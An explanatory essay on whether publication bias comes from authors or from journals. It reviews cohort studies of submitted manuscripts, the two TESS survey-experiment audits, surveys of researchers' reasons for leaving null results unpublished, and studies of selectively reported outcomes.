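# Does publication bias come from reviewers and editors or from authors?

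## How a result reaches print and where it can be lost

Publication bias occurs when a study's chance of being published depends on its result and not on its quality. Readers who see mostly successes in the published literature will think a treatment works better than it does. Researchers in psychology, medicine and the social sciences have worried about this bias since the 1950s, and there is now little doubt that it exists, but its source is harder to establish.

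In *Extent of publication bias in different categories of research cohorts*, Song, Parekh-Bhurke and colleagues (2009) pooled 48 cohort studies that tracked which research projects were later published in a journal. In the 12 cohorts that followed research from its inception, the odds of publication were 2.78 times as high for studies with positive results as for the others. Four other cohorts followed manuscripts already submitted to journals such as *JAMA*, the *BMJ* and the *Lancet*. There the ratio was 1.06, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.80 to 1.39, which is compatible with either no preference or a modest one. Journals therefore appear to accept null results about as readily as positive ones, even though studies with null results are less likely to be published.

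The natural inference is that authors hold back null results. Van Lent, Overbeke and Out (2014), in *Role of Editorial and Peer Review Processes in Publication Bias*, call this the usual view but add that bias may also arise after submission. Whether the inference is correct depends partly on what it means for bias to "come from" authors.

### The terms, with an example

Suppose a dental clinic wants to know whether text-message reminders reduce missed appointments. It sends reminders to 500 patients chosen at random and none to another 500. Of the patients who get reminders, 50 miss their appointments, compared with 75 of those who don't. Chance alone could produce a gap like that, so the clinic calculates a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if reminders had no effect. The p-value is about 0.02, and by a common convention a result is statistically significant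 when its p-value is below 0.05. The clinic therefore has a positive result, meaning one that is statistically significant or supports the hypothesis being tested.

If 60 people in the reminder group had missed their appointment, the p-value would have been about 0.16 and the clinic would have had a null result, one that is not statistically significant. Medical papers often call this a negative result. It would not show that reminders are useless, and *Common Biostatistical Problems and the Best Practices that Prevent Them*, CTSpedia's guide for clinical researchers, classes that reading of a non-significant test as clearly wrong. Sixty missed appointments is still a fifth fewer than 75, and the trial may have been too small to tell the effect from chance. This complicates the study of publication bias, because an editor who rejects a small, inconclusive trial may be judging its quality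 rather than its result.

Investigators also define positive and null results differently. Song and colleagues counted a result as positive if the original investigators had called it significant, favourable, important, striking or confirmatory. When they kept only the cohorts in which results were classified by statistical significance, the pattern remained, but with much less data. The odds ratio was 2.40 in four cohorts followed from inception and 1.15 in two cohorts of submitted manuscripts.

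The clinic with the null result could also look separately at younger patients, new patients, morning appointments, and so on. If reminders do nothing and the clinic makes 20 independent comparisons, the chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05 is about 64%. Trying several analyses and reporting the one that gives a significant result is called p-hacking. Unlike publication bias, it changes the result before anybody decides whether to publish it. *Publication and related biases in health services research* lists the two as separate things for investigators to look for.

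### Sterling's count and Rosenthal's drawer

The modern literature begins with Theodore Sterling's 1959 study of four leading psychology journals. Song and colleagues report that he found statistically significant results in 97% of the studies they published. Sterling, Rosenbaum and Weinkam (1995), in *Publication Decisions Revisited*, examined 11 major journals and again found that the published studies were unrepresentative of the research done. Song and colleagues treat such counts as indirect evidence, because other things can also raise the share of positive results. Researchers might, for instance, mostly test true hypotheses. Counts of published results also cannot show at what stage the others were lost.

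In *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results* (1979), the psychologist Robert Rosenthal described an extreme case in which no effect exists anywhere, journals print the 5% of studies that reach significance by chance, and the other 95% sit in file drawers at the lab. "File drawer" has since become the name for finished studies that were never published, most of which nobody wrote up.

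Rosenthal also proposed calculating how many unpublished studies, averaging no effect, it would take to reduce a published finding to bare significance. If the number is implausibly large, the finding is considered safe. Scargle (1999), in *The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference*, argued that this calculation wrongly assumes the unpublished studies average zero. Once researchers have removed the significant positive results, the remaining studies average slightly below zero. He worked through Rosenthal's own extreme case with 1,000 studies of a non-existent effect, of which the 50 most favourable reach print. Combined, those 50 give a p-value of roughly 10⁻⁴⁸, which looks like overwhelming evidence of an effect. Rosenthal's formula would then require about 78 unpublished studies for each published one to undo the finding, although there were only 19 for each published one in this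 case.

Non-publication biases the literature only when unpublished studies differ in their results from published ones. *Extent of Non-Publication in Cohorts of Studies Approved by Research Ethics Committees* estimates that only about 46% of approved studies end up as journal articles, with wide variation between cohorts. If the unpublished studies were a random sample of those approved, the published ones would still give the right answer on average.

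### From the finished study to print

Scargle lists 14 steps between carrying out a study and someone else's use of its data, including whether the author's institution will pay the journal's page charges. Each step involves a human decision, which the study's result can influence. Seven of the steps bear on whether publication bias comes from authors or from journals.

A null result can first be lost during analysis, when the research team may leave it out but still publish the study. In *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias*, Dwan, Altman and colleagues (2008) reviewed cohorts of clinical trials and distinguished whole studies that never appear from individual outcomes that researchers measured but left out of the published paper. Comparisons of papers with their original protocols showed that in 40–62% of trials the team had changed, added or dropped at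 least one primary outcome, the measure that is supposed to decide the trial. In three of the cohorts, the odds of being fully reported were 2.2 to 4.7 times as high for statistically significant outcomes as for nonsignificant ones.

The researchers next decide whether to write up the result, though a sponsor may have a say. *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2025), from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), tells authors to avoid agreements that interfere with their freedom to publish. Bias attributed to authors can therefore come from a company's legal department as well as from a postdoc. A decision not to write leaves very little trace, since there is no manuscript or rejection letter.

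Once they have written a manuscript, authors choose whether to submit it and where. They can send it to only one journal at a time, and *The Gatekeeper Effect* (2023), a model of how screening changes the behaviour of the people screened, assumes that both submitting and waiting leave them worse off. They therefore have little reason to submit a paper they expect to be rejected. Song and colleagues mention one cohort of psychological research in which investigators had submitted 74% of the studies with significant results and 4% of those without.

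At the journal, an editor reads the paper briefly and either sends it to reviewers or turns it down at once, which is called desk rejection. Rates vary widely. *Tenure Under Pressure* (2025), drawing on earlier work, reports that desk rejections make up 40–70% of decisions at many business and management journals. *Correlations between submission and acceptance of papers in peer review journals* (2019) found that one chemistry journal desk-rejected about a quarter of submissions, and a larger share in months when many papers arrived. Editors at this stage look for fit, clarity, sound methods and novelty. A null result might be marked down on novelty even if the editor has no view about null results as such.

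The remaining papers go to reviewers, experts who recommend acceptance, rejection or changes. The changes they request can lead authors to revisit the analysis and choose again which outcomes to show. The editor makes the final decision. *Uptake and outcome of manuscripts in Nature journals by review model* (2018) notes that editors base this decision on the reviewers' feedback, and therefore assumes that it reflects any bias the reviewers have. That assumption is reasonable, but journal records of acceptances and rejections combine the judgement of reviewers and editors.

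After a rejection, the authors can try another journal or give up. Song and colleagues point out that bias could enter here even if every editor were impartial, because researchers with null results might give up sooner.

### The arithmetic of loss

Some simple bookkeeping connects these stages. Take all finished studies of one kind, positive or null. Let W be the share that the researchers write up, S the share of written papers that they submit, and A the share of submitted papers that some journal eventually accepts. The chance P that a finished study reaches print is then W × S × A. Writing + for positive results and 0 for null results, and dividing one chance by the other, gives

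P₊ / P₀ = (W₊ / W₀) × (S₊ / S₀) × (A₊ / A₀)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(P₊ / P₀) = log(W₊ / W₀) + log(S₊ / S₀) + log(A₊ / A₀)

So the whole gap in publication rates between positive and null results comes from differences in how often they are written up, submitted and accepted. This is true by definition, whatever the people involved are thinking.

In a hypothetical example, researchers write up 90% of positive results and 40% of null results, then submit 95% of the positive papers and 75% of the null ones, and journals accept half of each. The ratio of the positive rate to the null rate is 2.25 at write-up, 1.27 at submission and 1 at acceptance. Overall, 43% of positive results and 15% of null results reach print, so a positive result is about 2.85 times as likely to be published. On a log scale, 77% of this gap arises at write-up, 23% at submission and none at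 acceptance.

Real data are harder to break down this way. Song and colleagues report ratios of odds (the chance of publication divided by the chance of non-publication), which do not multiply across stages in this way. In the made-up example, the odds ratio for the whole path is about 4.2, not 2.85. Song and colleagues' figures for different starting points also come from different sets of studies, so dividing 2.78 by 1.06 does not give the authors' share. Many investigators also never recorded the middle step, submission to a journal. In five of the 16 cohorts that Dwan and colleagues reviewed, the investigators did not consider whether studies had been submitted. An audit of survey experiments in the social sciences is valuable partly because it separates studies that nobody wrote up from those that were written up but not published.

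Resubmission blurs the acceptance term. Suppose every journal accepts 30% of what it receives, positive or null, and that after each rejection the authors of positive papers try again 80% of the time and the authors of null papers 40% of the time. If A is the journal's acceptance rate a, compounded over repeated attempts with a probability q of trying again, then

A = a / (1 − (1 − a)q)

This comes to 68% for positive papers and 42% for null ones. In the identity, the whole difference counts as a difference in acceptance, even though every journal treated both kinds of paper alike. A cohort study that follows manuscripts at a single journal would not show this difference.

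The identity does not capture p-hacking. If researchers turn 20 out of 100 null results into significant ones by reanalysis, those 20 studies are counted as positive from the start. W, S and A could then all be equal for positive and null studies, even though 20 null results have been lost without any study going missing.

### Three meanings of "comes from"

The claim that publication bias comes from authors can mean that null results are lost while authors have charge of them, that those results would reappear only if authors behaved differently, or that authors are to blame. People easily switch between these meanings, but the identity shows only where results are lost.

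In *Newsweek* in 1990, the psychologist Claire Etaugh said that if a study shows no differences, "you assume it won't be published", and until recently the assumption would have been right, so "you just file it away" (quoted in the dictionary site Word Spy's entry for *file-drawer effect*). The identity counts such a study as lost at write-up, not at acceptance. Yet on her account the author is responding to what journals do, and might write the study up if journals began to take null results and authors noticed. Another researcher might file the same result out of boredom, or because a new grant has started, and then no change at the journals would help. The counts at each stage would be identical in both cases. Telling them apart requires knowing what authors would do if journals behaved differently, which no tally of past decisions records.

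The same difficulty affects the figures for submitted manuscripts. Song and colleagues concede that authors consider the risk of rejection before they submit, so the null results that journals receive may not be typical of all null results. The statistician Stephen Senn uses this possibility to argue that equal acceptance rates do not show that editors are unbiased.

The standard definition of publication bias does little to settle who is responsible for it. Dickersin (1990), in *The existence of publication bias and risk factors for its occurrence*, defined it as a tendency of "investigators, reviewers, and editors" to submit or accept manuscripts according to their findings. *Towards a Sociology of Sociology* (2026) objects that such definitions combine what authors send with how journals receive it, and uses "publication reception bias" for the journals' part alone.

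Medicine, at least, has a written standard. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), the main ethical code for medical research on human participants, gives researchers, authors, sponsors, editors and publishers obligations over the publication of results, and requires that negative and inconclusive findings be made public. By that standard, a trialist who doesn't submit a null result is at fault, even if they correctly predicted that it would be rejected. An editor whose known preferences would have led to the rejection may also be at fault, even though they never received the manuscript.

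## What authors do with null results

To find out how many null results authors abandon, an investigator needs a list of studies made before their results were known. Most other methods start from the studies that can be found afterwards. One compares published studies with dissertations and conference papers, but the unpublished work may be of lower quality as well as less positive. Another checks whether small published studies report suspiciously large effects, but this assumes that all the studies measure comparable things. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, point out that neither method can show whether results disappeared at the writing stage or the editorial stage.

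Medical researchers have lists of this kind because ethics committees and trial registries record studies at the start, but the social sciences had very little like them. Franco and colleagues used Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation, as a substitute. TESS runs survey experiments on representative samples of American adults, free of charge to the researchers who propose them. In a typical experiment, randomly chosen groups of respondents see different versions of a question or image, and the researchers compare their answers.

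Researchers compete for places, and from 2010 TESS accepted about 23% of proposals. Its reviewers judge each design before any results exist, so the unpublished studies had passed the same review as the published ones. TESS also requires enough respondents to detect the expected effect, so a null result is less likely to be inconclusive, as the dental clinic's might have been. An experiment can still go wrong after approval, for instance if respondents don't notice the treatment, so results and quality may be somewhat related.

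### The first TESS audit

The TESS archive held 249 experiments from 2002 to 2012, nearly half of them by political scientists. Franco and colleagues searched for papers based on each experiment and read them to check that they used the TESS data. They then emailed the researchers behind more than 100 studies for which they had found no papers. They excluded seven studies published as book chapters and 21 whose results or publication status they could not determine, which left 221.

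Franco and colleagues called a result strong if the statistical tests supported all or most of the researchers' hypotheses, null if the tests failed to support all or most of them, and mixed otherwise. One null paper tested whether people find a claim more persuasive when it comes as testimony, and reported little effect on what respondents believed. A mixed paper found that a candidate's race and skin colour did not change how people voted but did change how white respondents rated the candidates' political qualities. The coders relied on the researchers' own descriptions and did not reanalyse the data, partly because the original proposals were not public and nobody else could be sure which comparisons the researchers had intended. Where nobody had written a paper, they used the researchers' emails or the description on the TESS website. According to slides they presented in December 2014,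 the three of them coded the papers independently and agreed about 90% of the time.

| Result | Not written up | Written up, not published | Published in a journal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 4 | 31 | 56 | 91 |
| Mixed | 10 | 32 | 40 | 82 |
| Null | 31 | 7 | 10 | 48 |

Researchers wrote up 96% of the strong results and 35% of the null ones. Journals eventually published 62% of the strong results and 21% of the null ones. The audit did not record submission separately, so the last two terms of the identity merge into one, the share of written papers that reached print:

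P(strong) / P(null) = (0.956 / 0.354) × (0.644 / 0.588) = 2.70 × 1.09 = 2.95

On a log scale, differences in write-up rates account for about 92% of the gap. Write-up matters even more for mixed results, which researchers wrote up 2.48 times as often as null results. Once written, mixed papers were slightly less likely than null papers to be published (56% against 59%).

The publication ratio of 1.09 is a much weaker finding than the write-up ratio of 2.70, because it depends on only 17 written null papers, ten of which reached print. Its approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.71 to 1.68, so the audit could easily have missed a moderate preference for strong results after write-up. The interval for the write-up ratio, 1.84 to 3.97, is well above 1, so researchers clearly treated the two kinds of result differently.

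The ratio of 1.09 also compares only the papers that researchers chose to write. They wrote up almost every strong result but only about a third of the null ones, presumably those they thought most interesting or publishable. Five of the ten published null papers appeared in top-tier journals, compared with 21 of the 56 strong ones, which is consistent with researchers mostly writing up their best null results. Nobody knows how many of the 31 unwritten null results journals would have published. If researchers had written them all up and journals had published a quarter of them, the publication rate for written null papers would have been 37%, and the ratio would have been about 1.7.

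The coding of results could also exaggerate the gap at write-up. Researchers who have written a paper have a reason to present its findings as favourably as possible, while those who have dropped a project may tell a colleague that it simply didn't work. Similar data could then be coded as strong in one case and null in the other. Franco and colleagues tested for this and concluded that the finding held even at unrealistically high rates of misclassification. It also held after they allowed for the researchers' discipline and publication record and the date of the study. The excluded studies make little difference either. Six of them had unknown results and no paper, and if all six results had been strong, the write-up rate for strong results would fall only from 96% to 90%.

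### The reasons researchers gave

Franco and colleagues received 26 detailed replies from researchers who had obtained null results and not written a paper. Fifteen said they had dropped the project because they believed null results had no chance of publication, even if they personally found them interesting. One blamed "the discipline's strong preference for p < .05". Nine had given the study a lower priority and turned to other work. The remaining two left null results from larger, representative samples unpublished, but eventually published papers supporting their original hypotheses using smaller convenience samples (people who are easy to recruit but do not represent the wider population).

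Expected rejection accounts for 58% of the replies and loss of interest for 35%. If the same proportions hold for all 31 unwritten null results, researchers abandoned about 18 of them because they expected rejection. Writing up those 18 would have raised the write-up rate for null results from 35% to about 73%. That would have closed most of the gap between null and strong results, but more than a quarter of null results would still have gone unwritten, compared with 4% of strong ones.

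This calculation takes the replies at face value, but there are reasons to doubt them. In their email template, Franco and colleagues asked whether a paper existed and, if not, what the experiment had found, but not why there was no paper. Researchers may also find it more comfortable to blame journals than to admit they got bored. The categories also overlap, since a researcher with several unfinished papers will naturally put the most publishable one first. A researcher who answered "low priority" may therefore have expected rejection without mentioning it.

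The replies are still evidence that authors have more than one motive for leaving null results unpublished. They show what these researchers believed about journals, but not whether they were right. Whether such beliefs make journals the cause of the bias is a separate question.

### The second audit

*The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* (Moniz, Druckman and Freese, 2025) repeated the audit on later projects. It again found researchers not writing up statistically insignificant results, but much less often than before. The detailed rates come from a 2023 working paper by the same team, *Knowledge Production Processes*.

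They surveyed researchers who had applied to TESS between October 2012 and January 2018, including those TESS had turned down, and received responses about 544 of 794 proposals. TESS had run 107 of these projects. In another 268 cases, TESS had declined the proposal but the researchers had collected and analysed data elsewhere, mostly from cheap online samples. The survey asked whether the result for the main hypothesis was statistically significant by whatever standard the researcher used. It asked separately whether the study had been written up, submitted and published, so the responses provide all three terms of the identity.

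| Stage | TESS, significant (61) | TESS, not significant (46) | Declined by TESS, significant (171) | Declined by TESS, not significant (97) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written up | 92% | 72% | 87% | 59% |
| Submitted, of those written up | 100% | 79% | 92% | 77% |
| Published, of those submitted | 82% | 81% | 72% | 80% |
| Published, of all analysed | 75% | 46% | 57% | 36% |

For the projects that TESS ran, the identity gives

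P₊ / P₀ = 1.28 × 1.27 × 1.02 = 1.65

Write-up accounts for about half of the log difference, submission for almost all the rest, and acceptance for about 3%. Researchers submitted all 56 papers they wrote on significant results, but held back seven of the 33 on insignificant ones. The first audit could not have shown this because it did not distinguish papers that journals rejected from papers that researchers never submitted. Seven papers are not many, but they suggest that some researchers write up null results and then don't submit them.

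For the declined projects the three ratios are 1.47, 1.19 and 0.91. The last is below one, and Moniz and colleagues suggest that journals may even prefer null results from these cheaper samples. They cite a statistically significant difference between the 22% of significant results that were submitted but not published and the 9% of insignificant ones. But those are percentages of all analysed studies, and researchers submitted a smaller share of the insignificant results. Among submitted papers, 72% of those with significant results and 80% of those with null results were published, a difference that could easily be chance with only 44 null papers.

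Comparing the two audits may overstate how much researchers' behaviour changed, because the audits classified results differently. Moniz and colleagues compare a publication gap of 41 percentage points in the first audit with about 30 in the second, and the share of null results left unwritten fell from 65% to 28%. The first audit classed 22% of projects as null, while the second had no mixed category and classed 43% of TESS projects as not significant. The later group therefore probably includes many results that Franco and colleagues would have called mixed, and researchers were already writing up most of those.

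Counting half of the earlier mixed studies as significant and half as not significant makes the audits more comparable. The earlier publication gap is then 24 points, smaller than the later one. The write-up gap still shrinks, from 34 points to 20, but a change of that size could be chance in samples this small. If all the mixed studies count as not significant, the earlier gaps are 23 points for publication and 27 for write-up. The evidence that researchers now write up more of their null results is therefore suggestive, and the evidence that the overall publication gap has narrowed depends heavily on how one counts the mixed studies.

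Moniz and colleagues attribute the rise in publication of null results to growing recognition that such results matter. They think the first audit probably encouraged researchers to write them up, as did the open science movement, which promotes practices such as replication and registering studies in advance. The timing fits, but they did not test this explanation. The publication rate for positive results also rose, from 62% to 75%, which greater respect for null results would not explain. Researchers who had published may have been more willing to answer the survey, although Moniz and colleagues checked a small sample of non-respondents' projects and found a similar pattern.

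The researchers TESS had turned down worked in the same climate, and they did not write up 41% of their insignificant results. We have no earlier figures for this group, so they may also have started writing up more of these results. Comparing projects completed before and after the first audit appeared in 2014 would better test the audit's influence, especially if someone also asked researchers why they had decided to write.

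### Evidence from medicine and from larger surveys

Medical researchers began following studies from ethics approval much earlier. In 1992 Dickersin, Min and Meinert published a follow-up of applications to two institutional review boards, the American name for research ethics committees. Franco and colleagues cite this and related work by Dickersin as evidence that studies mostly go unpublished because authors consider null results uninteresting and not worth pursuing. Expected rejection came first among the reasons in the TESS replies, but both explanations place the loss before submission.

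The size of the gap is also similar when the categories match. Grouping the mixed and null results in the first TESS audit gives an odds ratio for publication of 2.56, close to the 2.78 that Song, Parekh-Bhurke and colleagues found in cohorts followed from inception. Franco and colleagues emphasise a much larger gap, which comes from comparing strong results with null results and leaving out the mixed ones.

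*Why Are Medical and Health-Related Studies Not Being Published?* (Song, Loke and Hooper, 2014), the broadest source on reasons for non-publication, reviews 54 surveys that asked investigators why studies had not appeared in a journal. Half concerned conference abstracts, and only seven started from a cohort of research protocols. In the median survey, investigators had never submitted 85% of their unpublished studies.

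The most common reason authors gave for not publishing was lack of time or low priority, at a median of 33%. Negative or unimportant results accounted for 12%, fear of rejection for another 12% and actual rejection for 6%. These medians come from different sets of surveys, and only nine surveys reported on fear of rejection, so they are not a full breakdown of the reasons. The surveys also varied widely. Negative or unimportant results, for example, accounted for between 1% and 34%.

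On these figures, more authors left studies unpublished because they expected rejection than because a journal had rejected them. Song, Loke and Hooper suggest that the figure for actual rejection may be low partly because authors choose carefully what to submit. They also cite Brice and Chalmers, who found that only 12% of high-quality medical journals explicitly invited sound research regardless of its results, so authors who expected rejection had rarely been told otherwise.

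"Lack of time" is harder to interpret, because it biases the literature only if researchers find time for their positive results and not for their null ones. Song, Loke and Hooper note that prioritizing positive results would be a practical choice for someone hoping to publish in a prestigious journal. The surveys mostly asked about unpublished studies in general and didn't compare the time authors found for each kind of result, so they are better evidence of why studies go unpublished than of why null results go unpublished more often.

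Researchers in a later cohort gave much the same order of reasons. *An Inception-Cohort Study Quantifying How Many Registered Studies Are Publicly Shared* examined 169 studies that researchers had chosen to register on the Open Science Framework, a public repository where they can record a study before carrying it out. After at least four years, they had publicly shared 61.5% of the studies. When asked why they had not shared the rest, they most often mentioned practical problems such as lack of time or a change of job, followed by null results and then rejection in peer review.

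A much larger survey, released by the publisher Springer Nature, covered 11,069 researchers in 166 countries (Emery, O'Donnell and Dhand, 2025). Almost all (98%) said null results had value. Of those who had obtained such results, 68% had shared them in some form, but only 30% had submitted any to a journal. The obstacles they named included damage to their reputation, uncertainty about where to publish and a low chance of acceptance. Only 15% knew of journals that actively encourage null results.

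This fits the other evidence that authors hold back null results, but it doesn't measure how often they do. The 30% is a share of researchers, so someone who submitted one null result and abandoned ten counts as having submitted, and the survey gives no matching rate for positive results. Springer Nature also has an interest in the subject, because a low submission rate combined with a widespread belief that null results are valuable suggests that researchers should send publishers more papers. It recruited respondents from its own audience, and the report lists the company's journals among the places that consider null results. The finding could still be right, but the TESS audits are better evidence because they begin with a known set of studies.

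### Null results missing from published papers

Researchers can also publish a study but leave out its null results, as Dwan and colleagues found in medical trials. Because TESS publishes its questionnaires, readers can check for this in the social sciences. TESS also limits the number of questions multiplied by the number of respondents, so each extra question means a smaller sample. Researchers therefore probably had a purpose for most of what they asked.

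In *Underreporting in Political Science Survey Experiments*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2015) found that 30% of published papers reported fewer experimental conditions than the questionnaire contained, and roughly 60% reported fewer outcomes. About 80% left out at least one condition or outcome. In preliminary figures from their 2014 slides, the average questionnaire had 8.7 outcomes and the average paper reported 5.5.

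The online appendix to *Underreporting in Political Science Survey Experiments* illustrates the method with an article by Malhotra himself and Elizabeth Popp on how information about terrorism affects political attitudes. The experiment had four groups. One received no information about the threat, another read an estimate of the chance of an attack, and two saw different levels of the government's colour-coded warning system. Respondents then answered 11 questions. The published article covered the first two groups and four of the questions, including one on wiretapping and one on a military attack against Iran. It did not mention the colour-coded warnings or a question about building a fence along the Mexican border.

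The example also shows why some omissions are innocent. Two of the 11 questions could not be used to compare people who received information with those who did not, because one went only to the control group and the other only to the remaining groups. A count of missing outcomes will include some that were never meant to test the hypothesis. To show bias, one has to know whether the results for the missing outcomes differed from the reported ones.

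Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2016), in *Underreporting in Psychology Experiments*, found that of 32 published psychology studies, 41% left out at least one experimental condition and 72% left out at least one outcome. Only eight reported everything. For 17 of the studies, Franco and colleagues analysed the missing outcomes themselves and compared them with the published ones. About two-thirds of the reported tests were significant at the 5% level, compared with about a quarter of the unreported tests. The median p-value was 0.02 for reported tests and 0.35 for unreported tests, and the reported effects were roughly twice as large. The difference remained when they compared tests within the same study, so it does not arise only because some studies had both better results and fuller reporting.

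They could not be sure that the original researchers had run every analysis missing from the published papers. Even so, the papers made the experiments look much more successful than the questionnaires and data support.

These omissions also affect the 2014 audit. Franco and colleagues classed each written study based on its abstract, conclusions and account of the results, so a study could count as strong even if its authors had left out several disappointing outcomes. The 48 null studies in their table are the ones that still looked null after any such omissions. The table accurately counts the whole studies that authors never wrote up, but it may understate how many null results they leave out.

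Authors may not be solely responsible for these omissions. Franco and colleagues note that reviewers and editors sometimes ask for a paper to be streamlined, and an outcome with a null result is an obvious candidate for removal. Finding out who removed an outcome would require the manuscript as first submitted, because comparing the questionnaire with the published article shows only that the outcome was left out.

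## What journals do with the manuscripts they receive

Journals keep records of every submission, so an investigator with access to them can classify each manuscript by its result and check which ones the editors accepted. The main obstacle is getting access. When van Lent and colleagues asked six major general medical journals for access to these records, only the *BMJ* agreed. The journals that agree may be less biased than those that refuse, so the few existing studies may underestimate the bias.

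### Controlled trials at *JAMA*

In *Publication bias in editorial decision making* (2002), Olson, Rennie and colleagues followed 745 manuscripts submitted to *JAMA* between February 1996 and August 1999. Each reported a trial that assigned people to an intervention or a comparison group. Olson and colleagues called a trial positive if it reported a statistically significant difference (p < 0.05) in its primary outcome, even if that difference showed that a drug harmed patients. They were therefore looking for a preference for significant results rather than favorable ones.

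*JAMA* published 78 of the 383 positive trials (20.4%), 51 of the 341 null trials (15.0%), and four of the 21 with unclear results. Positive trials were 1.36 times as likely to be published as null ones (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.88). The positive trials might have been better studies, which would explain part of the difference. After Olson and colleagues adjusted for study characteristics and indicators of quality, the odds ratio was 1.30 (interval 0.87 to 1.96).

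They correctly reported no statistically significant difference, but that does not show that there is no real bias. The data are compatible with odds ratios from 0.87 to 1.96. If *JAMA* accepts 15% of null trials, the lower ratio implies that it accepts about 13% of comparable positive ones, a slight preference for null results. The higher ratio implies that it accepts about 26%, a preference for positive results that raises the chance of acceptance by more than 70%. *What do the JAMA editors say when they discuss manuscripts* (Dickersin, Ssemanda and colleagues, 2007) therefore goes too far when it cites the study as showing that any bias against negative results is small or absent.

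A preference at one journal has a smaller effect on the literature, because authors can send a rejected paper elsewhere. Suppose every journal accepted 26% of positive papers and 15% of null ones, and authors tried another journal after 80% of rejections, whatever the result. Journals would eventually accept 64% of the positive papers and 47% of the null ones, a ratio of about 1.36. That is still larger than the write-up ratio of 1.28 for the projects that TESS ran in the second audit. A preference at the top of Olson and colleagues' range would therefore matter, though their best estimate is much lower.

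Dickersin also sat in on 12 of *JAMA*'s editorial meetings in early 2003 and took notes while the editors discussed 102 manuscripts. She and her colleagues classified 2,376 phrases the editors spoke or wrote. Only 48, about 2%, concerned whether the results were positive or negative or how large the effect was, while 481 concerned design and methods.

The editors knew why she was there, however, and nearly all the manuscripts they discussed had already been through peer review. An editor can also reject a null result without mentioning that it is null. Dickersin and colleagues classified remarks that a paper was boring or added nothing as comments about interest, a category that contained another 95 phrases. Drummond Rennie, a deputy editor of *JAMA*, was an author of both studies, so they were not fully independent of the journal.

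### Other medical journals

Lee, Boyd and colleagues (2006), in *Predictors of publication*, covered more journals and more kinds of research. They followed 1,107 manuscripts submitted to the *BMJ*, the *Lancet* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*, which accepted 68, rejected 777 without review and rejected 262 after review. Manuscripts with significant results had slightly lower odds of acceptance (adjusted odds ratio 0.83), although Lee and colleagues had expected the odds to be higher.

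The interval around that figure runs from 0.34 to 1.96, so it is compatible with a strong preference either way. It is this wide because there were few null papers. Lee and colleagues report that 87% of submissions had significant results. They give this as 718 of 1,107, which would be 65%, so they presumably calculated the percentage only from manuscripts whose results they could classify. Among the accepted papers, 35 had significant results, or 83%, which implies that the three journals accepted only about seven null papers, too few to detect anything except an extreme bias.

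Lee and colleagues compared 123 accepted and rejected manuscripts, matched by journal and study design, and found that the odds of acceptance rose by 39% for every 0.1-point increase on a quality scale from 0 to 2.

Van Lent and colleagues worried that editors in the earlier studies may have behaved differently because they knew they were being watched. They therefore examined decisions that eight journals had already made, between January 2010 and April 2012, on 472 randomised drug trials. They also defined positive trials more strictly. A trial counted as positive only if its primary result was significant and favoured the drug, or if it was designed to show that two treatments were equivalent and did so. A trial in which the drug did significantly worse than the alternative counted as negative.

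| Cohort | Positive, accepted | Null or negative, accepted | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues, one journal | 78 of 383 (20%) | 51 of 341 (15%) | 1.30 (0.87–1.96) |
| Lee and colleagues, three journals | 35 of 718 (5%) | about 7 of 107 (7%) | 0.83 (0.34–1.96) |
| van Lent and colleagues, eight journals | 60 of 287 (21%) | 38 of 185 (21%) | 1.00 (0.61–1.66) |

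Van Lent and colleagues had also expected negative trials to do worse, but acceptance rates for positive and negative trials were almost identical, as were rejection rates at each stage. Editors rejected 47.0% of positive trials and 46.5% of negative ones without review, and another 31.7% of positive trials and 33.0% of negative ones after review.

The journals varied somewhat, despite the equal totals. *Annals of the Rheumatic Diseases* accepted 25 of 37 positive trials and only 8 of 19 negative ones, while six of the other seven journals accepted a higher share of negative trials than of positive ones. Without *Annals of the Rheumatic Diseases*, the acceptance rates are 14% for positive trials and 18% for negative ones. But leaving out a journal after seeing its figures is not much better than the dental clinic's search through subgroups. Most of the journals also supplied too few trials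 to support any conclusion about their editors.

In the unadjusted figures, a trial's sponsor seemed to matter much more than its result. The journals published 40% of the trials sponsored by drug companies and 13% of those with no industry involvement. Much of that gap disappeared when van Lent and colleagues adjusted for the numbers of participants and centres and for other characteristics, and the rest was not statistically significant. Even after adjustment, the odds of acceptance were nearly twice as high for trials with more than 100 participants as for smaller ones.

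Each of these cohorts is too small to settle the matter alone, so it helps to pool them. In 2009, before van Lent and colleagues' study, Song and colleagues reported a pooled odds ratio of 1.06, with an interval of 0.80 to 1.39. If journals accept 15% of null papers, that interval means they accept between 12% and 20% of comparable positive ones. Roughly combining this estimate with van Lent and colleagues' result, weighting each by its precision, gives an odds ratio of about 1.05, with an interval of 0.82 to 1.33. For the medical journals studied, a large preference for positive results among submitted papers is now unlikely, but a preference of a few percentage points is still quite possible.

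### A meeting that favoured positive results

By contrast, *Positive-Outcome Bias and Other Limitations in the Outcome of Research Abstracts* (Callaham, Wears and colleagues, 1998) found that abstracts with positive results were more likely to be accepted for a conference. The study followed all 492 abstracts submitted to the main annual American research meeting in emergency medicine in 1991, of which the meeting accepted 179. Positive results roughly doubled the odds of acceptance (odds ratio 1.99, confidence interval 1.07 to 3.84), as did a subjective rating of originality. Scientific quality did not predict acceptance.

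One possible explanation is that the selectors had little information beyond each study's claim and result. An abstract is only a few hundred words long, and 49% of these did not report on blinding (whether participants or assessors knew who had received which treatment). 24% did not report on randomisation, and some abstracts may have lacked both. A journal's reviewers can also look for weaknesses in the methods section.

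Over the next five years, 214 of the 492 studies appeared in full in 44 journals, and those with positive results were again more likely to be published. This difference is harder to attribute to journals. Callaham and colleagues knew which studies were published, but publication also depends on whether researchers write a paper and submit it. About 62% of the studies accepted for the meeting were later published, compared with 33% of those rejected. Some researchers may have taken the rejection as a sign that the study was not worth finishing. If so, a preference for positive results at the meeting would later look like a decision by authors.

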